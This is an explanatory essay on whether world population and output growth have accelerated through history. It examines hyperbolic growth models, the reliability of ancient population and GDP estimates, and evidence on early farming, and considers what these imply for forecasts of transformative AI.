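# Does history accelerate? Abrupt transitions in long-run growth and what they imply for forecasts of transformative AI

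## What it means to say that history accelerates

The growth of the human population and economy has sped up at least twice in the past 10,000 years, once as farming spread and again with the Industrial Revolution. Economists, historians and people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether there is reason to expect growth to speed up again, partly because they interpret the evidence differently and partly because they mean different things by "speed up".

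Much of the argument concerns gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year at constant prices. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, based on 4 million people with a subsistence income of $400 per person, and at about $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. That is a rise of about fifteen and a half doublings. If growth had been steady, each doubling would have taken about 775 years, and the world would have reached half its 2019 output around 1240. It reached that level in 2000, so the latest doubling took nineteen years. The figure for 10,000 BCE is very rough, but a tenfold error in it would only move the average doubling time to somewhere between 640 and 990 years.

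The doubling time of a quantity is the number of years it takes to double at its current growth rate. It is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so a quantity growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, and one growing at 0.1% a year doubles in about 700.

### Exponential and superexponential growth

Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays constant, so the doubling time stays constant too. It is superexponential when the percentage rate rises, so doubling times shorten. Exponential growth can be slow, although people often use the word to mean fast. A savings account that pays 1% a year grows exponentially.

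Two imaginary economies show how much it matters whether growth accelerates. Both start at size 1 and take 100 years to double. The first keeps doubling every 100 years. In the second, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 100 years, then 50, then 25, and so on.

| Size reached | Years needed, constant doubling time | Years needed, halving doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
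| 4 | 200 | 150 |
| 8 | 300 | 175 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 199.8 |
| about 1 million | 2,000 | 199.9998 |

The steady economy eventually exceeds any given size, but it is finite at every date. In the accelerating economy, the doubling times add up to 200 years, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 200. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. Roodman quotes Robert Solow, the economist behind the standard textbook model of steady growth, joking about the difference between passing every bound eventually and passing "any stated bound before Christmas". No real economy can be infinite, so a fitted curve with a singularity must fail at some earlier point.

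The accelerating economy's growth rate is proportional to its size: 0.5% a year at size 1, 1% at size 2, 2% at size 4. This is hyperbolic growth, the best-known superexponential curve. Rising growth rates do not have to end in a singularity. If successive doublings took 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 years (100 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on), doubling times would shrink towards zero, but their sum would grow without limit, so the economy would be finite at every date. Evidence that growth has accelerated therefore does not by itself show that the economy is heading for a singularity.

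The idea that history accelerates predates the data on long-run growth. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900. That is exponential growth at a constant rate; he got acceleration by assuming that doubling had taken 25 or 50 years in the eighteenth century. François Meyer published *L'accélération évolutive*, on the acceleration of evolution, in 1947. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend, recalled a conversation about technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

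### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"History accelerates" can mean only that change is faster now than in the distant past. It can also mean that the growth rate rises steadily as the economy gets bigger, or that the growth rate stays roughly constant for long periods and rises in a few abrupt steps. The three claims need different evidence and support different forecasts.

Growth is clearly faster than it was in the Stone Age, but the acceleration may already have ended. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, by Roodman's account, had fallen by half by 2020. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that GWP growth has risen greatly over 10,000 years, while output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for the past 150 years.

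Roodman defends the stronger claim that growth rises with size. He finds that, on average, the human economy has grown faster as it has become larger. He argues that a larger economy can put more resources into finding new ideas, and that one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent others from using it. If he is right, growth already under way would lead to the next speed-up without any special event. A long period in which the economy gets much bigger without growing faster counts against this claim, and Roodman reports that world growth over the last fifty years was slower and steadier than his curve implies.

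Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models history as a handful of eras (hunting, farming, industry), each with its own constant growth rate, regardless of the economy's size. Under this model, a century of steady growth is expected and does not rule out another jump. The model's weakness is that a forecast of the next jump has to rest on only two or three earlier ones.

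With sparse data, smooth and stepped acceleration can be very hard to tell apart. The imaginary economy with doubling times of 100, 50 and 25 years could follow a smooth hyperbola, with its growth rate rising every year, or it could grow at a fixed rate for each whole doubling and then jump to twice that rate. The two versions agree at every doubling and never differ by more than about 6% in between, which is well within the likely error of any estimate of ancient population. Larger steps are easier to detect, and in Hanson's account each era grows over a hundred times faster than the last.

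The pictures can also be combined in theory. Hanson considers the possibility that the chance of discovering a new way to grow is proportional to the size of the economy. Growth would then rise in steps, but the economy's size would roughly determine when they came.

### Level shocks and rate shifts

Roodman lists the Black Death, the collapse of Rome, wars, economic crises and the take-off of industry together as shocks to the human trajectory. This grouping makes sense for a statistical model, because each event departed from what earlier data would have led one to expect. But for a forecaster, the list mixes level shocks, which raise or lower output once, with rate shifts, which lastingly change how fast output grows.

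If a plague destroys 30% of the output of an economy that grows at 0.1% a year, close to the average pace of the past 12,000 years, and growth then resumes at 0.1%, output takes about 357 years to return to its old level. It stays 30% below the path it would otherwise have followed, but its doubling time does not change. If, without a plague, the same economy's growth rate rises from 0.1% to 3% a year, the economy is nineteen times as large a century later, rather than about a tenth larger.

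In this example, the Black Death corresponds to the plague and industrialisation to the move to 3%. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and finds that they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Economic historians also distinguish the Industrial Revolution from earlier booms, which the historian Jack Goldstone calls "efflorescences". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) summarise this literature in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and write that the Industrial Revolution was different because growth afterwards sustained itself. They cite the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who compares it to a phase transition, after which the old parameters of the system no longer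 hold.

The distinction is slightly less sharp if growth depends on size, because a smaller economy then also grows more slowly. In the hyperbolic example, a disaster that halves the economy at year 100, from size 2 to size 1, moves the singularity from year 200 to year 300. But the rule that links growth to size has not changed, so the economy follows the same path 100 years later.

A forecaster who wants to know whether growth will speed up again should look for rate shifts, which can be hard to recognise while they are happening. A new technology that gives the world a one-time 20% productivity gain, spread over ten years, adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. Until the decade was over, a forecaster could not distinguish this from a lasting rise in the growth rate using growth figures alone.

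### Two ways of drawing the past

Whether the farming and industrial revolutions look like breaks depends partly on the graph. On ordinary axes, GWP looks flat for thousands of years and then shoots up, which hides almost all change before 1800. A logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step multiplies output by ten, turns exponential growth into a straight line. Roodman's series still bends upwards on that scale, which shows that the growth rate has risen.

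Roodman then rescales time as well, putting equal spacing between 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047. On this graph, a curve of the hyperbolic family that reaches infinity in 2047 is a straight line. The data follow that line closely, and the two great revolutions shrink to "gentle ripples on a long-term climb".

The straightness of the line depends a good deal on the choice of end date. With 2047 as the end, the ninety years from 1947 to 2037 take up as much width as the nine centuries before them. If the end were 2500, they would take up less than a fifth as much, and the same data would turn sharply upwards near the right-hand edge. Roodman's 2047 is the median date at which his own model, fitted to this same series, goes to infinity (with a 95% range of 16 years either way). The straight line therefore shows that an accelerating curve can describe the series well, but it is not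 independent evidence for the date.

One of Hanson's graphs measures time back from 2050, a date he calls "somewhat arbitrary". Another needs no reference date because it plots the world economy's growth rate against its size. Exponential growth appears as a horizontal line, a growth rate that rises steadily with size as a slope, and a series of eras as a staircase. Hanson describes his own data as roughly a stair. Level shocks and rate shifts also look different on this graph. A plague moves the economy left, and recovery takes it back along the same path, while industrialisation moves it up to a higher growth rate, where it stays.

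The drawback is noise, because each growth rate is calculated from two estimates of size, and an error in one estimate distorts the rates for the periods before and after it. At 0.05% a year, an economy takes nearly two centuries to grow by 10%, and a 10% error at the end of that period can double the apparent growth or wipe it out. A graph without dates also cannot show when the next transition might come unless one assumes how quickly the economy will move along the bottom axis.

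### Transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, linked AI to this history by defining transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted a term that depended on AI's effects rather than on how closely it resembles a human mind. A system could qualify without matching people at everything, for example by doing all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that then transforms the economy, or by performing, at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016.

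The definition of transformative AI sets a higher bar than it seems to. Muehlhauser complains that most people who encounter it misunderstand it, in part because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. Electricity would probably not qualify, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that it changed daily life in many ways but find no change in measures of human well-being as extreme as the one that came with the Industrial Revolution. They also object that "comparable to the industrial revolution" remains vague. One way to make it more precise is to specify a growth rate. An Open Philanthropy report cites a version from Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, that defines transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. Davidson uses "explosive growth" for anything above 30% a year,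 at which the world economy would double in less than three years.

Karnofsky argues that it would be a mistake to dismiss another such transition as unprecedented or impossible, since two have occurred in about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300. This conclusion seems right but modest. Spreading two transitions evenly over 100 centuries gives a chance of about 2% per century. Justifying a much higher figure from history alone requires showing that growth rises with the size of the economy, or that transitions come closer together as the economy expands.

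The definition is also unclear wherever the history is unclear. If the Industrial Revolution was a small fluctuation on a smooth curve, a comparable change would continue that curve and might arrive without any visible break. If it was a step change, the sign of a comparable one would be a growth rate that leaves the range it has kept to for generations and does not return.

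## How population and output before modern statistics are estimated

Reliable figures for world population begin in 1950, when the United Nations series starts, and every earlier total is a reconstruction. In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, Newberry (2023) compares six of the main datasets and distinguishes three possible ways to estimate past populations: from people's genes, from archaeological remains, and by educated guesswork. All six datasets use guesswork, because genes and remains yield usable numbers for some regions and periods but not for the whole world over many millennia. A careful guess is the sum of regional estimates, each based on evidence such as an ancient census or the number of people a given kind of farming could feed.

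### A chain of borrowed figures

The usual population figures for the deep past go back to the ecologist Edward Deevey's "The Human Population" (*Scientific American*, 1960). He estimated that there were 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. He multiplied the area people occupied by a guess at how densely they lived there, using 85 million square kilometres and 0.012 people per square kilometre for 300,000 BCE. He later called his treatment "not very professional". In *Population and Technology*, Birchenall (2007) objects that Deevey assumed both area and density had kept rising, so his series accelerates by construction. Groups of foragers often died out and others later resettled the same land, which makes it risky to treat each newly occupied area as a permanent gain.

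Hanson replaced Deevey's population figures with about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE, from genetic evidence, and half a million around 750,000 BCE. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his essay on the human trajectory, Roodman (2020) doubts that these are an improvement and returns to Deevey's figures. The genetic figure covers only the breeding population from which living people descend, and the half million comes from a 1984 calculation whose stated inputs multiply to 9.65 million.

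The main source for population over the past 12,000 years is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They worked region by region, relied heavily on estimates from the 1940s, and based their figure for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on the density of present-day gorillas. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, considers their figures before 1500 little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy, which is a serious problem when using the numbers to test how population and economic growth affect each other.

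Later authors built on these two sources. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) tested whether larger populations grow faster, using the atlas for 10,000 BCE to 1900 and Deevey for earlier dates. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, and the economist Charles Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable*, took their population figures from Kremer. Angus Maddison, whose estimates dominate the history of world output, drew heavily on the atlas for dates before 1500. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) describes the History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which takes most of its figures before 1950 from the atlas, Maddison and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci. Livi-Bacci's early figures come from Jean-Noël Biraben, who explained that he collected published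 numbers for each country, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past. Our World in Data's *Population, 10,000 BCE to 2023*, where many readers find these numbers, uses HYDE.

According to Roodman, published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%. This agreement is little reassurance that the totals are accurate, because it mostly reflects copying rather than independent estimation, so an error in the atlas also appears in Kremer, De Long and HYDE. De Long himself remarked that the estimates are the same but that this does not make them correct.

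The world series also disagree about the population in 5000 BCE, which matters a great deal for the history of farming. Kremer gives 5 million people and HYDE gives 19 million. The growth rates below are calculated from the two sets of population figures.

| Period | Growth per year, Kremer's figures | Growth per year, HYDE's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.004% | 0.03% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 0.05% |
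| 1–1000 CE | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| 1000–1700 CE | 0.12% | 0.09% |

Growth rises about sixteenfold around 5000 BCE in Kremer's numbers but less than doubles in HYDE's. If HYDE is right, most of any acceleration must have come earlier. HYDE begins in 10,000 BCE, so it has no period before farming to compare against. Newberry gives typical growth as roughly zero for hunter-gatherers and 0.1% a year for farmers, but the hunter-gatherer figure has to come from sources like Deevey.

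### How large the errors could be

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues give their population estimates a margin of error of ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700 and ±75% for 1 CE. Their best estimate for 1 CE is 232 million people, with a range of 58 million to 406 million. For 10,000 BCE they give a margin of ±95% in one place, but their stated range of under 10,000 to 8.9 million people, around a central estimate of 4.4 million, amounts to ±100%.

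These margins combine the spread of published estimates with the compilers' judgement, and they have no stated probability. For 1 CE the compilers chose margins well beyond the published range of 170 to 330 million, which is sensible because the published figures borrow heavily from each other. They acknowledge that their pre-1950 sources are few, disputed for some regions and probably on the low side, but they accept the numbers in part because the resulting growth rates look plausible. That is reasonable for a land-use database, but it is circular when the growth rates themselves are in question.

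Even with errors this large, the estimates show that population grew faster in the industrial period than in the ten millennia before 1 CE. If the true figures for 10,000 BCE and 1 CE are within 95% and 75% of the estimates, respectively, average growth between those dates was between 0.02% and 0.08% a year. Between 1700 and 1900 it was between 0.37% and 0.68%, so the slowest growth the margins allow for the industrial period is nearly five times the fastest they allow for the earlier one. The estimates can't establish a similar acceleration at the start of farming, because HYDE's range for 5000 BCE is 2 million to 36 million, which means the population could have fallen over the previous five millennia.

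### Turning population into output

Estimates of output before 1500 are mostly estimates of population multiplied by an assumed income. In De Long's tables, population grows about a hundredfold between 10,000 BCE and 1500, while income per person, before an adjustment for new goods, rises from $344 to $512 a year in 1990 dollars. The GWP estimates for this period therefore have nearly all the faults of the population estimates, as well as some others.

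De Long estimated early incomes from a pattern in Maddison's income and population figures for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, in which each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed that the link was Malthusian, meaning that people who produced more above subsistence raised more surviving children, and applied it backwards for a million years. In effect, he set income per person at about $340 when the population was not growing and added $1,165 for each percentage point of growth. Roodman questions whether a relationship from the period when countries were escaping Malthusian conditions can describe the period when those conditions held.

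The method also counts some acceleration twice, because when population growth speeds up in Kremer's figures, De Long's formula raises estimated income too. The same change, which may be mistaken, therefore raises GWP through both population and income.

De Long's estimates can be checked against Maddison's, and the two disagree even about whether income per person rose or fell in the first millennium CE. De Long has it rising from $404 in 1 CE to $494 in 1000, while Maddison has it falling from $467 to $453. Over the next five centuries, De Long finds a rise of about 4% and Maddison one of 25%. De Long's $90 gain over the first millennium reflects a difference in population growth of less than 0.08 percentage points, which is far too small to measure for the ancient world. Combined with Kremer's population figures, De Long's incomes imply that GWP grew by 91% over the first millennium, and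 Maddison's imply 51%.

Roodman uses Maddison's incomes from 1 CE onwards and the $400 subsistence income for 10,000 BCE and earlier. He fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. He points out that this assumption is wrong for the Black Death. His series shows world income per person falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think that survivors in Europe became richer.

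De Long's preferred series contains a further adjustment, for goods that did not exist in 1800. He estimated that about three-quarters of spending in the 1990s went on such goods and, "somewhat arbitrarily", multiplied the growth of output per person since 1800 by four. Some adjustment is reasonable, because ordinary price indices miss much of the value of new goods such as antibiotics and the telephone. But this one adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth over two centuries, and De Long made no such correction for earlier inventions, so it widens the gap in growth rates between the industrial period and everything before it. Roodman leaves the adjustment out for this reason. Hanson's growth eras are based on the series that includes it.

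These early income figures are still in use. Our World in Data's long-run GDP series, last updated in July 2026, uses Maddison's 2010 database to extend back to 1 CE.

### Radiocarbon dates as a count of people

Archaeology provides evidence of population that is independent of Deevey and the atlas. Plants and animals take in radioactive carbon while they are alive. After they die, half of what remains decays every 5,730 years, so a laboratory can date charcoal, seeds or bone by measuring how much is left. More people light more fires and throw away more bones, and archaeologists can therefore collect the dates from a region and use the number in each period as a rough index of population.

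Each radiocarbon measurement gives a spread of possible dates, often a century or more wide. Researchers add these spreads together and read the height of the combined curve as relative population. To see whether a bump in the curve is more than noise, they simulate many sets of dates from a smoothly growing population and check whether the real curve falls outside the simulated range.

A change in way of life can look like population growth in the index if people start leaving more datable remains per head. Farmers dig storage pits and build houses, for example, while mobile foragers may leave little more than a hearth. Archaeologists are also keener to date some periods than others. Birchenall adds that the available methods are better at detecting population explosions than crashes.

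The gradual destruction of old sites matters most for judging whether growth has accelerated. Erosion and ploughing have had longer to destroy older remains, so fewer survive. In *Correcting temporal frequency distributions for taphonomic bias*, Surovell, Finley and colleagues (2009) estimated the loss by comparing dated volcanic deposits on land with the record of eruptions in Greenland ice, which preserves the layers. They found that the number of surviving deposits falls with age *t*, in years, roughly in proportion to (*t* + 2,176)^−1.39.

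If a population stayed constant and always left the same amount of rubbish, its surviving remains would, under this formula, seem to grow at a rate of 1.39 / (*t* + 2,176) a year *t* years ago. That is 0.01% a year 12,000 years ago and 0.03% a year 2,000 years ago, with about five and a half times as many remains from the later date. This apparent growth accelerates, and its curve belongs to the hyperbolic family, so a growth model fitted to uncorrected dates could show a singularity even though the population never changed.

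Researchers can correct for this by dividing the count for each period by the expected survival rate. The correction assumes that hearths and bones everywhere disappear at about the same rate as volcanic ash, which cannot be exactly right. Since long-run growth before industry was only a few hundredths of a per cent a year, a modest error in the correction could substantially change the estimated growth rate. Sharp rises and falls over a few centuries are more reliable evidence, because the survival rate changes little in that time.

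### Population size from genes

Geneticists estimate past population sizes from the DNA that people have inherited. Two people's most recent shared ancestor usually lived longer ago in a large population than in a small one. Mutations accumulate at a roughly known rate, so the number of differences between two people's DNA gives an approximate date for that ancestor. With many samples, geneticists can reconstruct a family tree and use the timing of its branches to estimate how the population grew and shrank. A cluster of branches indicates rapid growth.

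The dates are only as accurate as the assumed mutation rate. The method also estimates the number of people who contributed to the later gene pool, which can be much smaller than the number alive. Birchenall notes that current techniques cannot fully separate the effect of a population's size on genetic diversity from the effect of its age. Diversity is highest in sub-Saharan Africa, for example, which could mean that its population before farming was the largest in the world, the oldest, or both.

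Estimates based on the genes of living people are also biased towards success, because a farming community that boomed and then died out without descendants leaves no trace in those genes. Comparing surviving lineages therefore tends to make the spread of farming look steadier and more successful than it was.

### What happened when farming arrived

The best-known genetic study of farming is *Rapid, global demographic expansions after the origins of agriculture* (Gignoux, Henn and Mountain, 2011). It used complete sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, and separated lineages associated with farmers from those associated with hunter-gatherers. It found distinct expansions in Europe, south-eastern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa within the past 10,000 years, matching the archaeological dates for farming in each region. The farming populations grew about five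 times as fast as hunter-gatherers had in their own earlier expansions.

A factor of five is a clear acceleration, but it is much smaller than the ratio of about 250 between the growth rates of Hanson's hunting and farming eras. Much of the gap arises because Gignoux and colleagues compared farmers with foragers who were expanding, while Hanson's rate for hunters averages over some two million years, including all the periods of decline and no growth. Forager populations could evidently grow quite fast for a while, but on Hanson's figures they did not sustain that growth.

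Skeletons provide evidence of birth rates. When birth rates are high, young people make up a large share of both the living and the dead. The French demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel measured the proportion of juveniles in prehistoric cemeteries, leaving out the youngest children, whose bones often do not survive. The proportion rises abruptly where farming replaces foraging. In *When the World's Population Took Off* (2011), he estimated that women came to have about two more children each. Newberry points out that higher mortality could have offset the extra births.

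A forager population stays constant if each couple has four children and two of them survive to have children of their own. If farming raises births to six per couple and half the children still survive, the population grows by half every generation, or about 1.6% a year. After a thousand years it would be more than ten million times as large. No population grew that much, so child deaths must have risen, or births fallen back, within a few centuries at most.

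Radiocarbon dates from Europe fit that picture. Shennan, Downey and colleagues (2013), in *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe*, combined dates from central and north-western Europe between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago and tested each region against simulations of steady growth. Population typically rose quickly after farming arrived and later fell sharply. The researchers found no link between these declines and climate, and suggested that the causes lay within the farming societies, though they called this speculative.

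Disease is one possible cause of population decline. Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues (2024, *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers*) tested DNA from 108 people buried in Scandinavia and found the plague bacterium in at least 17% of them, in three separate waves over about 120 years. This makes epidemic decline more plausible in that region, but we cannot infer from infected skeletons how many people the plague killed. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024, *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*) compared radiocarbon series from a much wider area, covering 30,000 years. They found that farming and herding societies were more prone to downturns than others but also recovered better, so instability was not unique to the first European farmers.

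Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, report the result that is hardest to reconcile with the idea that farming raised the growth rate. They estimated that forager populations in what are now Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04% a year over several millennia, the same rate as European societies that were moving to farming during that period. HYDE's estimates of world population from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE also show average growth of 0.04% a year. Zahid and colleagues suggest that the global climate or human biology set the pace of long-run growth. If so, the speed-up that others attribute to farming may be due in good part to the end of the last ice age, which came shortly before farming began.

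This result calls for some caution because people had only recently settled the Americas, and their population may have grown faster there than that of foragers in regions that were already full. Loss of sites alone would mimic growth of 0.01 to 0.02% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, which is too little to produce the whole 0.04% but enough for the correction to matter. An average over thousands of years is also compatible with brief surges, so the result does not contradict the European booms or the jump in births.

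Together, the studies support an abrupt transition within regions, at least in Europe, where archaeologists have collected the most dates. Births rose and populations surged within centuries of farming's arrival. The evidence that growth rates stayed permanently higher is much weaker. A region that could feed more people per square kilometre filled up, and its population then fluctuated around a higher level. The regional record therefore resembles an upward level shock more than a rate shift, although improvements in crops and tools could have raised the level repeatedly.

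### Why regional jumps can look smooth in a world total

Farming began at different times in different regions. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues estimate that in 4000 BCE North Africa and the Middle East had nearly two-thirds of the world's 21 million hectares of cropland, while North America had almost none. People in China were still domesticating rice between 6000 and 4000 BCE. Birchenall dates the independent origin of African farming even later.

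A simple example shows what this does to a world series. Take ten regions of equal size, each growing at 0.01% a year until it adopts farming and at 0.1% from then on. One region adopts it at the start and another follows every 500 years. Every region changes pace overnight, but the world growth rate, which is an average weighted by population, climbs slowly:

| Years since the first region adopted farming | World growth per year |
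|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 2,000 | 0.08% |
| 3,000 | 0.09% |

A researcher with only the world total would see three thousand years of gradual acceleration. Growth would appear to rise with world population, but only because both rose as farming spread. Regional crashes would also be hard to detect. If a region with a tenth of the world's people loses 30% of them, the world total falls by 3%, far less than the uncertainty in any ancient estimate.

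World population series have begun to use archaeological dates. Version 3.4 of HYDE, released in 2024, added radiocarbon data on when farming began across Eurasia, according to the version list from the Copernicus Land Change Lab at Utrecht University, which hosts HYDE. Klein Goldewijk (2025) has since replaced it with version 3.5, in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*. Better dates for the start of farming should improve the maps, but they do not show how many people lived in a region before or after it. Using these dates also makes HYDE a less independent check on the radiocarbon studies. Regional counts of dates are still more informative than the world total about whether the shift to farming was abrupt.

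## Single curves fitted to the whole of history

Several researchers have fitted a single curve to the world totals, even though those totals are weak data. A curve that runs from the first farmers to the present can be extended directly into a forecast, and fitting it doesn't require deciding beforehand which events were turning points. Most of these studies use the same equation, in which the growth rate rises with the total.

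### The equation and the date of infinity

Let y be the size of the population or economy and dy/dt the amount it gains per year. The superexponential equation is

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Dividing by y gives the growth rate, g = s × y^B. The constant s is the growth rate at size 1, and B is the scale exponent. Each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles, as in the imaginary economy whose doublings took 100, 50 and 25 years. If B is 0.55, the growth rate rises by 46% with each doubling.

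The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow the quantity x = y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. By the chain rule, x falls by the same amount, s × B, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and when x is zero, y is infinite. Starting from size y₀, the size after t years is

y = (y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

and y reaches infinity after y₀^(−B) / (s × B) years. Since the current growth rate g equals s × y₀^B, this simplifies to

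years left = 1 / (g × B)

The imaginary economy had B = 1 and began with growth of 0.5% a year, so the formula again gives 200 years. Because the formula uses only B and the present growth rate, it is a quick way to check any forecast from a fitted curve.

The solution also explains the straight line on the graph with two logarithmic axes. Size is proportional to the time left raised to the power −1/B, so with B = 0.55 the economy grows about 65-fold whenever the time left shrinks to a tenth. Roodman's line through GWP reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten years before its end date, and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

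Other equations describe acceleration without a singularity. Roodman cites a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. In a version with a single variable, each doubling of that variable adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, rather than multiplying it by a fixed factor as in the superexponential equation. Whether a fitted curve has a singularity therefore depends partly on the choice of equation.

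### A doomsday for population

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) was the first paper to show how closely the equation follows world population. It starts from ordinary exponential growth, in which births and deaths are both proportional to the number of people. Under that assumption, two villages that each grow at 1% a year also grow at 1% when counted together, whether or not the villagers ever meet. This is implausible for humans, who compete for land and food, which slows growth, and also cooperate and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. Larger populations have more of both kinds of contact, so the paper lets the growth rate vary with a power of population.

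They used 24 published estimates of world population between the start of the Common Era and 1958. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the best-fitting exponent was about 1, which makes the growth rate proportional to population. The years-left formula then reduces to 1/g, so the growth rate in any year is one divided by the number of years remaining. The table compares the population figures that Roodman later assembled from the atlas and Maddison with a hyperbola with B = 1 that ends in November 2026.

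| Period | Growth per year on the hyperbola | Growth per year in Roodman's series |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 CE | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| 1000–1700 | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| 1700–1900 | 0.47% | 0.48% |
| 1900–1958 | 1.05% | 1.09% |

The hyperbola fits the data since 1700 remarkably well for such a simple rule. Before 1700 it grows too fast. If it passes through the true population of 1958, it implies about 100 million people in 1 CE, compared with 168 million in the series. The gap is well within HYDE's margins of error for the ancient world, so the early figures are too uncertain to confirm the curve or rule it out.

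The date was partly a joke. Roodman suspects that the three authors first chose Friday 13 November 2026 somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the curve with that date fixed. In their subtitle, von Foerster and colleagues also made the forecast conditional, writing that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" in the last two millennia. The press was less careful about this condition, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". World population kept up with the curve until about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and then fell behind as birth rates declined.

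A later refit suggests that the hyperbola fits only part of history. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was at first exponential, at about 0.03% a year, then gradually sped up, and followed a hyperbola only from around 1700. He extrapolated this hyperbola to a singularity in 2030, which would require population growth of about 14% a year in 2023. Actual growth that year was around 1%, so the date must reflect earlier centuries rather than recent decades.

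### Growth regressed on size

Von Foerster's method fits a curve that gives population as a function of the year. It treats any difference between the curve and the data as an error that has no effect on later years. If a plague kills a third of the population, the curve still gives the same population for the next century.

Kremer's regression avoids much of this problem. He calculated the average growth rate between each pair of neighbouring dates in his population series and regressed it on population at the start of the interval. A plague therefore lowers both the starting population for the next interval and the growth rate predicted from it. He justified the equation with a model in which income per person stays at subsistence and more people produce more new technology.

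Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112, using data from 1 million BCE to 1960. At that value, each doubling of population multiplies its growth rate by about 2.3. Another of Kremer's specifications gives 1.03, close to von Foerster's exponent. If the growth rate did not depend on population, B would be 0, which is more than ten standard errors below the main estimate.

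That precision is somewhat misleading, because the standard error measures the scatter of the points, not errors in the population figures themselves. Deevey's early figures accelerate by construction, so some of the relationship Kremer found between population size and growth was built into the data. The series also ends just before world population growth peaked, so it omits the later years, when population was the largest in history but its growth rate was falling.

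Roodman identifies a further problem with how Kremer's method handles long gaps between dates. The method treats growth over each interval as a fixed function of the starting population plus a random error of standard size. That is reasonable over five years. But over 5,000 years, a lucky early century makes the population larger, which raises growth in the following centuries and magnifies the effect of later luck. Applying the five-year rule a thousand times in a row therefore makes extreme outcomes more likely than Kremer's single step of 5,000 years does.

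### Letting shocks change later growth

Roodman's own model, in a technical paper that he dated June 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026, takes this process to its limit. Random shocks arrive at every instant, and each one alters the size on which all later growth depends. He borrowed the mathematics from finance, where it describes the price of an asset that drifts and fluctuates continuously. In his equation, Y is GWP:

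dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first bracket contains the superexponential equation and a constant rate of gain or loss, δ, which could represent forgotten knowledge or worn-out tools. In the last term, dW is a new small random step at each moment, equally likely to be up or down, and σ sets the typical size of the steps.

As in the earlier hyperbolic example, a disaster postpones the singularity. If an economy with B = 0.55 is 700 years from its singularity and loses 30% of its output, the wait grows by about 150 years. An early run of good luck has the opposite effect. According to Roodman's summary, when he simulated histories from the GWP of 10,000 BCE, one of twenty exploded by 3000 BCE and others had still not exploded by 5000 CE. In this model, the timing of take-off depends heavily on chance, even though every history has the same tendency to accelerate.

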